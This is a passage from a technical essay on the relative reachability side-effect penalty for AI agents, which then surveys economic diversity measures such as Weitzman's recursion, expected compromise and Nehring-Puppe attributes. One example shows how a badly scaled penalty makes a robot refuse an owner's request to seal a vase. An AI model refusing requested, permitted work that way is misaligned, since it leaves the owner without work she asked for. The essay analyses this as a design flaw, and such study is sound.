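Relative reachability thus weights each kind by $m_j$, the number of duplicate states it contains. If all the $m_j$ are equal, every kind has the same weight, however many states each contains. But a kind with 98 states has 98 times the weight of a kind with one, even though nobody decided that it should matter more.

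Detail therefore harms the penalty only when it belongs to some outcomes and not to others. The arrangement of shards is one such detail, because only a broken vase has shards. The paperclip's position would be another if the paperclip could lie in a hundred places while a certain drawer was open but in only one while the drawer was shut. The penalty for jamming the drawer shut would then be a hundred times the penalty for jamming it open.

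### A hundred vases

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when there are many things to protect. Imagine a room with 100 vases, each either whole or broken, and a robot that can break them but not mend them. A state specifies the condition of every vase, so there are $2^{100}$ states, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At first all the vases are whole and the robot can reach every state. After it has broken $k$ of them, only the other $100 - k$ can still vary, which leaves $2^{100-k}$ states. The penalty is

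$$d = 1 - \frac{2^{100-k}}{2^{100}} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5, half the maximum. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. The total penalty for breaking all 100 is only about twice the penalty for breaking one.

The first version of the paper requires the penalty to grow with each further irreversible effect. Relative reachability satisfies this requirement because $1 - 2^{-k}$ rises with every broken vase. But after ten vases the rise is so small that it hardly protects the remaining ninety. Krakovna's "what the hell effect" therefore still occurs, but after a few breakages instead of one.

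A penalty of 0.5 is strangely high for breaking one vase in a hundred. For every state that the robot loses by breaking the first vase, it keeps one in which the other 99 vases are in exactly the same condition. Yet the formula counts each lost state in full, as if the robot could reach nothing similar. Adding a vase that the robot never touches doubles the lost and kept states alike, just as the paperclip multiplied both equally, so the penalty for the first breakage is 0.5 whether the room contains one vase or a million.

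A finer description of the shards changes the result again. If each broken vase can lie in 98 arrangements, a vase has 99 possible conditions, and the penalty for breaking $k$ vases becomes $1 - (98/99)^k$:

| Vases broken | Penalty with one broken condition per vase | Penalty with 98 broken conditions per vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.638 |

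The last column looks more sensible in one respect, because breaking the hundredth vase still adds over a third as much penalty as breaking the first. But the penalty for breaking the first vase is now about fifty times smaller. Both the size of the penalty and the rate at which it levels off depend on how someone chose to describe broken vases.

### Discounting and tuning

In the environment with the glass case, discounting still leaves a much larger penalty for sealing the vase than for breaking it, even though states no longer all contribute equally when $\gamma_r$ is below 1. If every state the robot can still reach is one step away, the penalty is $(1 + \gamma_r)/100$ for breaking the vase and $(1 + 98\gamma_r)/100$ for sealing it. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, these come to 0.0199 and 0.9802, almost the same as without discounting. At $\gamma_r = 0.5$, they are 0.015 and 0.5.

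Heavy discounting can nearly close the gap if the duplicates are far apart in time. Suppose breaking the vase always produces the same heap of shards, and sweeping it into any other arrangement takes ten steps. At $\gamma_r = 0.5$ the penalties are then 0.0150 and 0.0155. But at that rate any state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.001, so the robot would be nearly indifferent to anything that takes ten steps to do. Discounting depends on how long a state takes to reach, not on whether it resembles one the robot can already reach. Near-duplicates are often close together, because turning a state into a very similar one usually takes little work.

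In the room with 100 vases, discounting mostly scales down all the penalties by a similar proportion. If each breakage takes one step and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the penalty is about 0.304 for breaking the first vase and about 0.606 for breaking all of them, so the first vase still accounts for about half of the total.

The scaling factor $\beta$ can't repair the penalty either, because it multiplies every loss by the same amount. Suppose that on one job the robot could save 1 point by knocking over the vase. To prevent this, the designer needs $0.02\beta$ to be more than 1, so $\beta$ must be above 50. On another job, the owner asks the robot to seal the vase in its case, which then has a penalty of more than 49.5 points. If she values this at 20 points, the robot will refuse, so no scaling factor gives the right behaviour on both jobs.

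Krakovna told AXRP that lowering $\beta$ gradually from a high value relies on a broad range of values at which the agent both completes its task and avoids side effects, and that a designer who takes large steps might skip the range. In Box, the upper end of this range was forty times the lower, but in the example of the two jobs, no value of $\beta$ achieves both.

The problem is worse in the room with 100 vases. With $\beta = 20$, the penalty is 10 points for breaking the first vase and about a hundredth of a point for the eleventh. The designer would need a $\beta$ of about $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ to make the penalty for the hundredth vase 10 points, and the robot would then never break the first vase for any reason. The automatic adjustment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has formal guarantees on how often the agent will violate a limit, but it would not change the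 ratio between two penalties if the scores came from a count of states.

### Describing the environment more coarsely

The designer could also try to remove duplicates before counting. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, points out that if a state included the position of every air molecule, no agent could restore an earlier state. Krakovna replies that the description of a state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference relevant to what people want. She hopes a household robot will learn suitable features as it works, such as which objects are in the room and what colour they are. A designer could then define the penalty over those features. She has not tried this and says she doesn't know how hard it would be.

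Merging states is the right remedy for exact duplicates. If nobody cares how the shards lie, the 98 heaps become one state, and breaking the vase and sealing it both get a penalty of 2/3. The owner may still think that breaking it is worse, but sealing it no longer gets the larger penalty.

The remedy helps less with near-duplicates. Krakovna gives the example of a person who prefers green vases to red ones. The description then has to distinguish the colours, so a green vase and a red vase count as two states, as different from each other as either is from a heap of shards. A coarse description can treat two states as the same or as entirely distinct, but not as slightly different. In the room with 100 vases, there may be no states to merge, because people care whether each vase is whole. All $2^{100}$ states then remain, and breaking the first vase still makes half of them unreachable.

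### Future tasks drawn at random

The future-task bonus that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, which rewards an agent for remaining able to complete an unknown next task, leads to the same count. Each possible task is to reach one particular goal state $g_i$, and the bonus is

$$\beta \, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_t, s'_t)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that $g_i$ will be the goal, and the paper sets it to $1/|S|$ for every state. $D(s_t)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and a smaller constant before that. $V_i$ is the value of being able to reach the goal, and it depends on comparing the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline. If the real agent reaches the goal first, it must wait for the reference agent before it collects its reward, so it gains nothing by preserving access to a goal that would have been out of reach anyway.

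In a world without chance, let the real agent need $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$. The reward arrives when the slower of the two has reached the goal, so

$$V_i = \gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \min\big(R(s_t; g_i),\; R(s'_t; g_i)\big)$$

The second equality holds because $\gamma$ is below 1, so that more steps mean a smaller number. For any two numbers, $\min(a, b) = b - \max(b - a, 0)$. Applying this to every goal and averaging gives

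$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_i V_i = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_i R(s'_t; g_i) \; - \; d(s_t; s'_t)$$

The last term is relative reachability, and the term before it depends only on the baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent can't influence that earlier term, so it can increase the average only by reducing the relative reachability penalty. The equivalence doesn't hold with a stepwise baseline, because the agent's earlier actions help determine the baseline.

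On this view, counting states amounts to forecasting what people will ask for. In the environment with the glass case, the forecast gives a 98 per cent chance that the next request will be for one exact arrangement of shards, and a 1 per cent chance that someone will want the vase free. In the room with 100 vases, a typical request would be for about fifty particular vases to be broken. Real requests are rarely like this, because someone who wants flowers in one vase usually doesn't mind what condition the other 99 are in.

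Krakovna and colleagues defend their simple goals by arguing that more complex tasks often break down into them. For example, an agent that has avoided breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This is a good argument that the goals cover most of what people might want, but it doesn't show that they cover it in sensible proportions. Of the 100 possible goals, one is the free vase and 98 are heaps of shards, which together outweigh it.

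The method did well in the paper's own tests, which included puzzles where an agent has to collect coins without pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. With two boxes, an agent with no bonus caused two side effects per episode, and one with an exactly computed bonus caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but estimating the values with a neural network reduced the side effects from 3 to about 1.04 per episode. Like Box, these puzzles have few objects and no outcome that is divided into many more states than the others.

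To train the network, the researchers drew ten goals at a time from a store of 100 states the agent had encountered. Sampling makes the calculation feasible but keeps the bias. In the example with the glass case, ten goals drawn at random from the 100 states would have about an 81 per cent chance of all being heaps of shards. With those goals, the penalty for breaking the vase would be zero, though the average penalty over many draws would still be 0.02.

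The paper leaves the choice of $F$ to future work and suggests that designers might learn it from human feedback. They could then give the free vase more weight than a heap of shards. But the room with 100 vases has $2^{100}$ possible goals, too many for anyone to rate one at a time. The designer therefore needs some rule about which states resemble each other, so that a person's judgements about a few goals can be extended to the rest.

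## Measuring diversity from distances between options

People can judge similarity at three levels of detail. They can say only whether two options are similar, rank pairs by similarity (a bus is closer to a train than to a glass of wine), or give each pair a number for how similar its options are. Economists have proposed diversity measures for each level, mostly for people's opportunity sets or endangered species.

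### Counting groups of similar options

Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, count groups of similar options instead of individual options. Their rule needs only a yes-or-no judgement of whether each pair of options is similar. They divide a set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then count the groups. A traveller choosing between a train and a red car therefore has more freedom of choice than one choosing between a blue car and a red car, because the two cars fit into one group while the train and the car need two.

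Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give the example of a new left-wing party entering politics in two countries. The first country already has a centrist party and four right-wing parties with nearly identical platforms. The second has a centrist party and four left-wing parties that closely resemble the new one. If the centrists resemble neither wing, the new party raises the number of groups of similar parties from two to three in the first country and leaves it at two in the second. On this view, similarity is judged objectively or by social norms, not by each voter's opinion. One could, for example, compare the parties' policies on tax, education and defence.

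*On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri, 2001) shows that the rule is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms. The first is indifference between no-choice situations. The other two take similarity into account, one on monotonicity and one on combining sets.

Counting groups of similar options ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus count as two groups, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, each forms its own group and the rule becomes the cardinality rule. Merging similar states before counting them has the same limitation.

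A yes-or-no judgement of similarity also needs a cutoff, which can make an option add more to the count for a larger set than for a smaller set within it. Suppose an orange car is similar to both a red one and a yellow one, but red and yellow are too far apart to count as similar. The three cars then need two groups, because all three can't share one. If only the orange car is available, adding the yellow one leaves the count at one. If the red and orange cars are both available, adding the yellow one raises the count from one to two, even though the orange car that resembles it is in both sets.

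### Measuring the range

Ranking pairs of options by dissimilarity gives more information than a yes-or-no judgement of whether two options are similar. Gravel and Bervoets (2004), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, assume that someone can say which of two pairs is more dissimilar, though not by how much. One of the rules they derive, the maxi-max criterion, compares two sets using only the most dissimilar pair in each.

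Other measures of the same type start from numbers. E. F. Rosenbaum measures the freedom a set offers by the largest distance between any two of its options. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in space and uses the *convex hull* of a set, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A larger hull means more freedom of choice. When options differ in only one respect, the hull is the line segment between the two extremes, so its length equals Rosenbaum's distance.

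These measures also rank the train and the red car above the two cars. But they deal with near-duplicates too drastically, by leaving out every option between the extremes. Van Hees gives the example of political opinions arranged on a scale from left to right. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and one government lets people express only the opinions at 0 and 10, while another allows every opinion. The range is 10 in both countries, so both would have equal freedom of speech by these measures.

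Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this conclusion. She argues that the extreme opinions are the main factor in freedom of speech, and that being allowed to express the ordinary opinions between them doesn't increase it. Van Hees replies that in many Western countries people may express any position except extreme right-wing ones. If they may express everything from 0 to 9, the range is 9, so by this measure they have less freedom of speech than people who may express only the two extremes. That is hard to accept. Rosenbaum concedes that such cases are a problem and considers taking the number of options into account as well.

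In their survey chapter *Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe mention a lexicographic refinement of the maxi-max criterion that breaks ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs. This would rank the full scale above its two ends alone. But it would still rank the range from 0 to 9 below the two ends, because the comparison stops as soon as one set has a larger maximum dissimilarity.

Nehring and Puppe argue that no ranking of pairs can show whether many moderate differences outweigh one large difference. A measure that makes this comparison needs distances on a scale where it makes sense to say that one pair is twice as far apart as another.

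### Adding the distance to the nearest option

The economist Martin Weitzman worked on diversity because he wanted to know how to spend a limited conservation budget. Weitzman, in *What to preserve*, argues that the question of how best to preserve diversity is ill defined until someone specifies how to value it. His proposal in *On Diversity* (1992) starts from the idea that a new option should add its distance from the nearest option already in the set:

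$$V(S \cup \{x\}) - V(S) = \min_{y \in S} d(x, y)$$

Here $V(S)$ is the diversity of the set $S$, and a single option has a diversity of 0. With the same distances as before, 10 between a train and any car and 1 between two cars, the train and the red car have a diversity of 10, and the two cars have a diversity of 1. All three together have a diversity of 11, whichever order one adds them in:

- red car, blue car, train: $0 + 1 + 10 = 11$
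- red car, train, blue car: $0 + 10 + 1 = 11$
- train, red car, blue car: $0 + 10 + 1 = 11$

Adding the blue car to the train and the red car increases diversity by only 1, while adding a ferry at a distance of 10 from both would increase it by 10. But near-duplicates still add up. Twelve cars in different colours have a diversity of 11, slightly more than a train and one car.

The order in which options are added often matters. Van Hees mentions holidays in Greece that differ only in length. If the distance between two holidays is the difference in weeks, adding holidays of one, two and three weeks in that order gives a total of $1 + 1 = 2$. Starting with the one-week and three-week holidays and adding the two-week holiday last gives $2 + 1 = 3$. The formula therefore gives no definite value for the set.

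A short calculation shows when this happens. Let the three distances between three options be $a \leq b \leq c$. One begins with some pair and adds the remaining option at its distance from the nearer member:

| Distance between the first two options | Distance added by the last option | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ |
| $b$ | $a$ | $a + b$ |
| $c$ | $a$ | $a + c$ |

The totals agree only if the two largest distances, $b$ and $c$, are equal. A distance with this property for every three options is an *ultrametric*. Weitzman proved that the formula gives every set a single value if and only if the distance is an ultrametric.

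Ultrametrics arise in evolutionary trees. If the distance between two species is the time since their last common ancestor, a human and a chimpanzee are equally far from a pig, because both share the same last common ancestor with the pig. Many distances are not ultrametrics. In the room with 100 vases, one might measure the distance between two states by the number of vases whose condition differs. If no vase is broken in the first state, only vase 1 is broken in the second, and only vases 1 and 2 are broken in the third, the pairwise distances are 1, 1 and 2, as with the three holidays.

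### The general recursion

For distances that are not ultrametrics, Weitzman proposed a recursion that removes one option at a time and chooses the option that gives the largest total:

$$V(S) = \max_{x \in S} \Big( V(S \setminus \{x\}) + \min_{y \in S \setminus \{x\}} d(x, y) \Big)$$

This amounts to trying every order of adding the options and keeping the highest total. The train and the two cars still have a diversity of 11, because every order gives the same total. The three holidays have a diversity of 3.

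For any three options the recursion gives $a + c$, the smallest distance plus the largest, so the middle distance makes no difference. This explains a tie that Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, finds counterintuitive. Organisms A and F are 21 apart, and B and C are each 9 from A, but B is further than C from F. The sets {A, B, F} and {A, C, F} both have a value of $21 + 9 = 30$, although the first seems slightly more diverse.

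A more serious problem is that an option can contribute more diversity to a larger set. If only the two-week holiday is available, adding the three-week one raises diversity from 0 to 1. If the one-week holiday is also available, adding the three-week one raises diversity from 1 to 3. Its contribution doubles from 1 to 2, even though the two-week holiday, the one nearest to it, is in both sets. This happens because the best order for the three holidays starts with the shortest and the longest, so the recursion counts the full distance of 2 between them, plus 1 for the holiday in the middle.

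Nehring and Puppe call this property counterintuitive, since a new option should add less as the set grows. A measure is *submodular* if an option never contributes more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Weitzman's measure is submodular when the distance is an ultrametric, because enlarging the set can never increase a new option's distance to the nearest option in it. The measure may not be submodular for other distances. The rule that counts groups of similar options can also fail to be submodular, as the yellow car showed.

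### The cost of computing the recursion

Ten options can be added in more than three million different orders. Weitzman found a way to avoid trying them all. If $g$ and $h$ are the two closest options in $S$, then

$$V(S) = d(g, h) + \max\big(V(S \setminus \{g\}),\; V(S \setminus \{h\})\big)$$

For the three holidays, $g$ and $h$ can be the one-week and two-week holidays, which are 1 apart. Removing the one-week holiday leaves a set worth 1, and removing the two-week holiday leaves a set worth 2. Adding the distance to the larger of these values gives $1 + 2 = 3$. But each step leads to two smaller sets, and each of those may lead to two more. With 50 options, this doubling can produce about 280 trillion branches.

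Whether a fast method exists was an open question until Arenas, Merkl and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* that the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems, many of which researchers have tried for decades to solve quickly. The paper is about databases, where a search may return thousands of answers and the user wants to see a few varied ones.

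Their proof uses a known hard problem. Given a network of $n$ points, some of which are linked, find the largest group in which no two points are linked. Turn each point into an option, and let the distance be 1 between linked points and 2 between unlinked ones. Suppose the largest unlinked group has $k$ members. The best order begins with this group, whose members after the first add 2 each. Every remaining point has a link to someone in the group, or the group could have been larger, so each of them adds 1. The total is

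$$V = 2(k - 1) + (n - k) = n + k - 2$$

No order gives a larger total, because the first point and all the points that add 2 must form an unlinked group. Anyone who could compute $V$ quickly could therefore find $k$ quickly by subtracting $n - 2$.

The same construction exposes an error in *The Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2001). The paper describes a procedure that repeatedly removes the option with the smallest distance to the rest, breaking ties by comparing the next smallest distances, and so on. The set's diversity is the sum of the distances at which options are removed. The paper includes a theorem that this sum always equals Weitzman's value. The sum is quick to calculate, so if the theorem were true, an NP-hard problem would have a fast solution.

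An invented set of seven options shows that the theorem is false. Option $c$ is at distance 1 from $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Each $a_i$ is also at distance 1 from a partner $b_i$, and all other distances are 2. The procedure removes $c$ first, because $c$ has three options at distance 1 and no other option has more than two. This adds 1 to the total. Three pairs remain, and removing one member of each adds 3. The last three options are all 2 apart and add 4, for a total of 8. But Weitzman's recursion can start with $c$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, which are all 2 apart and together worth 6, and then add each $a_i$ for 1 more. Its value is 9. The axioms that Bossert and colleagues offer for their procedure therefore don't justify Weitzman's recursion when the two differ.

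Diversity is easy to compute when the distance is an ultrametric. Arenas and colleagues show that one can arrange $n$ options in a tree in time roughly proportional to $n^2$, and then quickly find the most diverse selection of a given size. Their example is a database of cars that lists make, model, colour and year, in that order. The distance between two cars depends on the first entry where they differ: 1/2 for make, 1/4 for model, 1/8 for colour and 1/16 for year.

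This distance is always an ultrametric because it ignores every entry after the first difference. A blue Honda and a blue Toyota from the same year are 1/2 apart, and so are a green Honda and a black Toyota from different years. A designer who forces distances into a tree to make them easy to compute may lose similarities that people care about. The computation would also remain infeasible for the room with 100 vases, since $n^2$ steps are far too many when $n$ is $2^{100}$.

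### Four equally spaced options

The difficulty with distances that are not ultrametrics extends beyond Weitzman's recursion. Van Hees proved that no ranking can satisfy two plausible conditions when four of the options are equally spaced along a line. The first is that all single options offer equal freedom. The second is his restricted independence axiom, under which a new option breaks a tie between two sets in favour of the set it is further from. If one set is already ahead, it stays ahead unless the new option is closer to it than to the other set.

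Van Hees defines the distance from a set to an option as the distance from the set's nearest member to that option. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. The proof derives two contradictory rankings.

1. By the first condition, $\{1\} \sim \{4\}$. Add 3 to both sets. It is two weeks from 1 and one week from 4, so $\{1, 3\} \succ \{3, 4\}$.
2. Now add 2 to both. Its nearest neighbour is one week away in each set, so the set that was ahead stays ahead: $\{1, 2, 3\} \succ \{2, 3, 4\}$.
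3. Start again from $\{1\} \sim \{4\}$, but add 2 first. It is two weeks from 4 and one week from 1, so $\{2, 4\} \succ \{1, 2\}$.
4. Add 3 to both. Its nearest neighbour is again one week away in each set, so $\{2, 3, 4\} \succ \{1, 2, 3\}$.

Step 4 contradicts step 2. The proof doesn't assume that the ranking is transitive or that it compares every pair of sets, so giving up either property would not remove the contradiction.

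Nehring and Puppe describe a measure for options along a line that avoids the contradiction. It adds up the distances between neighbouring options in the set. If $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the options from left to right, and a single option again counts as 0, then

$$V(S) = \sum_{i=2}^{m} d(x_i, x_{i-1})$$

On this measure $\{1, 3\}$ has a value of 2 and $\{3, 4\}$ has a value of 1. After both gain the two-week holiday, both have a value of 2. This violates restricted independence, which requires $\{1, 3\}$ to still rank higher. The two-week holiday is one week from its nearest neighbour in either set, but it lies between the holidays in $\{1, 3\}$ and outside those in $\{3, 4\}$. Its position affects how much it adds on this measure, whereas under restricted independence only the distance to the nearest member matters.

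This seems to be the right assumption to drop. Both $\{1, 2, 3\}$ and $\{2, 3, 4\}$ contain three holidays spaced a week apart, so a measure based on distances alone should give them the same value.

If distance is the difference in weeks, the distances between neighbours add up to the distance between the shortest and longest holidays. The measure then becomes the range, and the free-speech objection applies again. Making distance level off as the gap in weeks grows avoids this. Suppose that holidays one week apart are at a distance of 1, and that those two weeks apart are at a distance of 1.5. Adding the two-week holiday to $\{1, 3\}$ then raises diversity from 1.5 to 2, while adding it to $\{3, 4\}$ raises diversity from 1 to 2. Options in the middle now increase diversity, but by less than options that extend the range.

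Van Hees's contradiction still holds for these new distances, because the proof requires only that neighbouring options be equally far apart and that options two places apart be further from each other than neighbours are. A measure on the line must therefore violate restricted independence in either case.

An ultrametric avoids the problem in another way, because four such options can't exist in it. The first three would have distances of 1, 1 and something larger, but in an ultrametric the two largest distances among any three options must be equal. Weitzman's measure satisfies both of van Hees's conditions in an ultrametric. All single options have a value of 0, and each new option adds its distance from the nearest option already in the set.

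### Other distances between a set and an option

Van Hees considers whether a different distance between a set and an option would help. Using the furthest member instead of the nearest leads to the same kind of contradiction with four equally spaced options. Using a weighted average of the nearest and furthest distances leads to one with five options, if a somewhat stronger condition replaces restricted independence. He attributes these failures to each distance using only one or two members of the set.

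A measure that uses every distance can satisfy his conditions. One such measure ranks sets by the sum of all the distances between their members, and defines the distance from a set to a new option as the sum of the option's distances to each member. But this measure handles near-duplicates badly. The train and the red car have a total of 10. Adding a blue car adds 10 for its distance from the train and 1 for its distance from the red car, which raises the total to 21 even though the new car differs from the red one only in colour.

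Van Hees makes the same complaint with points on a line. If two options are at 0 and 10, a new option at 5 adds $5 + 5 = 10$ to the sum of distances. A new option at $-0.01$ adds 10.02, although it is almost a copy of the option at 0. He therefore tries requiring that an option very close to an existing one add no more than an option far from all of them. The sum and the average of the distances both conflict with this condition if the more distant of two options must also add more to a given set.

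Dividing the sum by the number of options doesn't fix the measure. Nehring and Puppe point out that such a measure jumps when two options become identical. The train and the red car now score $10/2 = 5$. As the distance between the blue car and the red car shrinks towards 0, the score for all three vehicles approaches $20/3$, or about 6.67. When the two cars become identical, only two options remain and the score drops to 5.

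### Expected compromise

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise* (2010), takes into account options that a person doesn't have. Imagine that someone wants one particular option, picked at random from all the possible ones, and has to settle for the most similar option available. The *expected compromise* is the average dissimilarity between what she wants and what she gets. If $X$ is the set of all possible options and $A$ is the set of available ones, it is

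$$C(A) = \frac{1}{\#X} \sum_{x \in X} \min_{a \in A} d(x, a)$$

A set offers more freedom of choice when its expected compromise is smaller. If everything is available, the expected compromise is 0.

On the scale of political opinions from 0 to 10, people who may express only the two extremes have an expected compromise of $25/11$, or about 2.27, because someone at 5 has to move five places, someone at 4 has to move four, and so on. People who may express everything from 0 to 9 have an expected compromise of only $1/11$, because the one forbidden opinion is one place from a permitted one. The measure therefore ranks the second set of options above the first, as van Hees expected, while range measures rank the first above the second.

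Expected compromise never lets an option contribute more to a larger set, whatever the distances are. When a new option $y$ becomes available, the compromise for someone who wants $x$ falls by

$$\max\Big(\min_{a \in A} d(x, a) - d(x, y),\; 0\Big)$$

As $A$ grows, the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $A$ can only shrink or stay the same, so the benefit of adding $y$ can't increase. The reduction in expected compromise is therefore submodular, even if the distance isn't an ultrametric. It is also easy to compute when $X$ is small enough to list, because it requires at most one distance for each pair of a possible option and an available option.

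The four holidays show how the measure avoids van Hees's contradiction. The expected compromise is 0.5 weeks for $\{1, 3\}$ and 0.75 for $\{3, 4\}$, but adding the two-week holiday to both reduces it to 0.25 for each. The measure therefore violates restricted independence in the same way as the measure on a line. It also violates indifference between no-choice situations, because the expected compromise is 1.5 weeks if only the one-week holiday is available and 1 week if only the two-week holiday is. This result will seem strange for a measure of freedom of choice to anyone who thinks a single option never offers any choice. It may be an advantage for side-effect penalties, because it can be worse for a robot to leave a house permanently in one state than in another.

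The result depends heavily on which options are in $X$, the *reference population* over which the measure takes its average. Suppose the possible ways to travel are a train, a ferry, a bicycle, a red car and a blue car. Let the two cars be 1 apart and every other pair 10 apart. The measures then give these values, with a lower expected compromise meaning more freedom of choice:

| Available options | Groups of similar options | Largest distance | Weitzman's measure | Expected compromise |
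|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Train, red car | 2 | 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Train, red car, blue car | 2 | 10 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Train, ferry, bicycle | 3 | 10 | 20 | 4.0 |

Expected compromise gives the same value to a train and two cars as to a train, a ferry and a bicycle, which are three quite different ways of travelling. Anyone without a car has to make a large compromise in two cases out of five, because two of the five options in the reference population are cars. If a green car is added to the list of possible options, even though nobody can use it, the train and two cars score better. Their expected compromise is then 3.5, while that of the train, ferry and bicycle rises to 5.

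Adding near-duplicates to the reference population thus changes the result a lot, even though making them available changes it little. Unequal probabilities can correct this. With the original five options, suppose the train, the ferry and the bicycle each have a probability of 1/4 and the two cars 1/8 each. The expected compromise is then 5 if the train and two cars are available, and 2.5 if the train, ferry and bicycle are. This ranking stays the same however many car colours are on the list, as long as all the cars together keep a probability of 1/4. But the distances alone don't determine these probabilities, so someone has to decide how likely a person is to want a car at all.

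## Measuring diversity from weighted attributes

A distance measures how far apart two options are, but not in what respect they differ. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) start from the options' features and derive the distances from them. In their model, the diversity of a set is the total weight of the features that at least one member has. Each feature counts once, however many members have it.

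### Features as sets of options

Nehring and Puppe illustrate the model with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. They represent each feature by the set of species that have it and call this set an *attribute*. Being a mammal is the attribute {whale, rhinoceros}. Features shared by exactly the same species, such as being a mammal and breathing air here, form one attribute, and their weights are added together.

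Let $\lambda_A$ be the weight of attribute $A$, which can't be negative. The diversity of a set $S$ is

$$v(S) = \sum_{A \,:\, A \cap S \neq \emptyset} \lambda_A$$

The sum covers every attribute that has at least one member in $S$. A function of this form is a *diversity function*.

The train and the two cars need only four attributes. Let "train" have a weight of 10, "car" 9, and "blue" and "red" 1 each, and suppose the train is neither blue nor red. Each vehicle on its own then has a diversity of 10, and the larger sets compare with Weitzman's distance-based measure as follows:

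| Available options | Attributes present | Total weight | Weitzman's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car | car, red, blue | 11 | 1 |
| Train, red car | train, car, red | 20 | 10 |
| Train, red car, blue car | train, car, red, blue | 21 | 11 |

The totals are 10 higher in every row because Weitzman's measure gives a single option a value of 0. The differences between the sets are the same.

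Each option can be drawn as a shape whose area is the total weight of its attributes. The shapes of options that share attributes overlap, and the diversity of a set is the area its shapes cover together. *Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025) develops such a geometric approach for database searches. The approach can express any diversity function of Nehring and Puppe's type without listing every attribute.

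Carter's total for the actions open to a person is also a diversity function. Its attributes are cells of space and time, and an action has a given cell as an attribute if its effects would occupy that cell.

### What a new option adds

A new option $x$ adds the weight of every attribute that it has and that no existing member has:

$$v(S \cup \{x\}) - v(S) = \sum_{A \,:\, x \in A,\; A \cap S = \emptyset} \lambda_A$$

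The red car adds 10 to the diversity of a set containing only the train, because both "car" and "red" are new. It adds only 1 to a set containing only the blue car, because only "red" is new. The model therefore violates Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom, as a measure must if it is to count near-duplicates for less.

The formula also implies that every diversity function is submodular. A set keeps its attributes as it grows, so every attribute that $x$ adds to the larger set would also have been new to the smaller one. Since no weight is negative, $x$ can't add more diversity to the larger set than to the smaller one. Neither the rule that counts groups of similar options nor Weitzman's general recursion is always submodular, so neither is a diversity function.

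If $y$ is the only existing option, the amount that $x$ adds is the *dissimilarity* of $x$ from $y$:

$$d(x, y) = v(\{x, y\}) - v(\{y\}) = \sum_{A \,:\, x \in A,\; y \notin A} \lambda_A$$

With the weights above, this gives a distance of 10 between the train and either car and 1 between the two cars, the same distances used to compute Weitzman's measure.

The dissimilarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. A smartphone can do everything a pocket calculator can and much else, so the phone may be very dissimilar from the calculator while the calculator's dissimilarity from the phone is 0. The two directions give the same dissimilarity for every pair exactly when all single options have the same value. That condition is Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, indifference between no-choice situations, so a designer can keep or drop the axiom by choosing the weights.

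Near-duplicates are worth more when existing options may disappear. Suppose a traveller has the train and the red car, but the red car has a 30 per cent chance of breaking down. A blue car then adds 1 for its colour and an expected $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$ for being a car, or 3.7 in total.

Nehring and Puppe apply this reasoning to a choice between saving a species of rhinoceros and saving a unique local species that still has a fair number of distant relatives. The local species adds more diversity at first. But all rhinoceroses are endangered, so the saved species may eventually be the only one left with the attributes they share. The choice depends partly on how heavily society discounts the future.

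### Recovering the weights

The diversities of all the sets determine the weights. In the example, removing both cars from the full set lowers its diversity from 21 to 10, a loss of 11. Removing either car alone lowers it by only 1, because the other car still has the attribute "car". The remaining loss, $11 - 1 - 1 = 9$, must be the weight of "car".

Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, give the general formula:

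$$\lambda_A = \sum_{S \subseteq A} (-1)^{\#(A \setminus S) + 1} \, v(X \setminus S)$$

Here $X$ is the set of all options and $X \setminus S$ is what remains after removing $S$. The formula produces exactly one set of weights for any function that gives the empty set a value of 0, so two people who agree on the diversity of every set must also agree on the weights.

The formula can also produce negative weights, and then the function is not a diversity function. For example, a measure on three options might give 1 to any single option and 2 to any larger set. This measure is submodular because successive options add 1, 1 and 0. But the formula gives a weight of 1 to each attribute that exactly two options have, and $-1$ to the attribute that all three have. A diversity function must satisfy a stronger condition, *total submodularity*, which applies similar inequalities to any number of sets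 at once. This condition is also sufficient if adding options never lowers the value.

In practice, nobody could find the weights this way for a large collection. Ten options have 1,023 possible attributes, one for each non-empty set of options, but at most 90 dissimilarities, counting both directions. If the dissimilarities were enough, using them would save a lot of work.

### Hierarchies and lines

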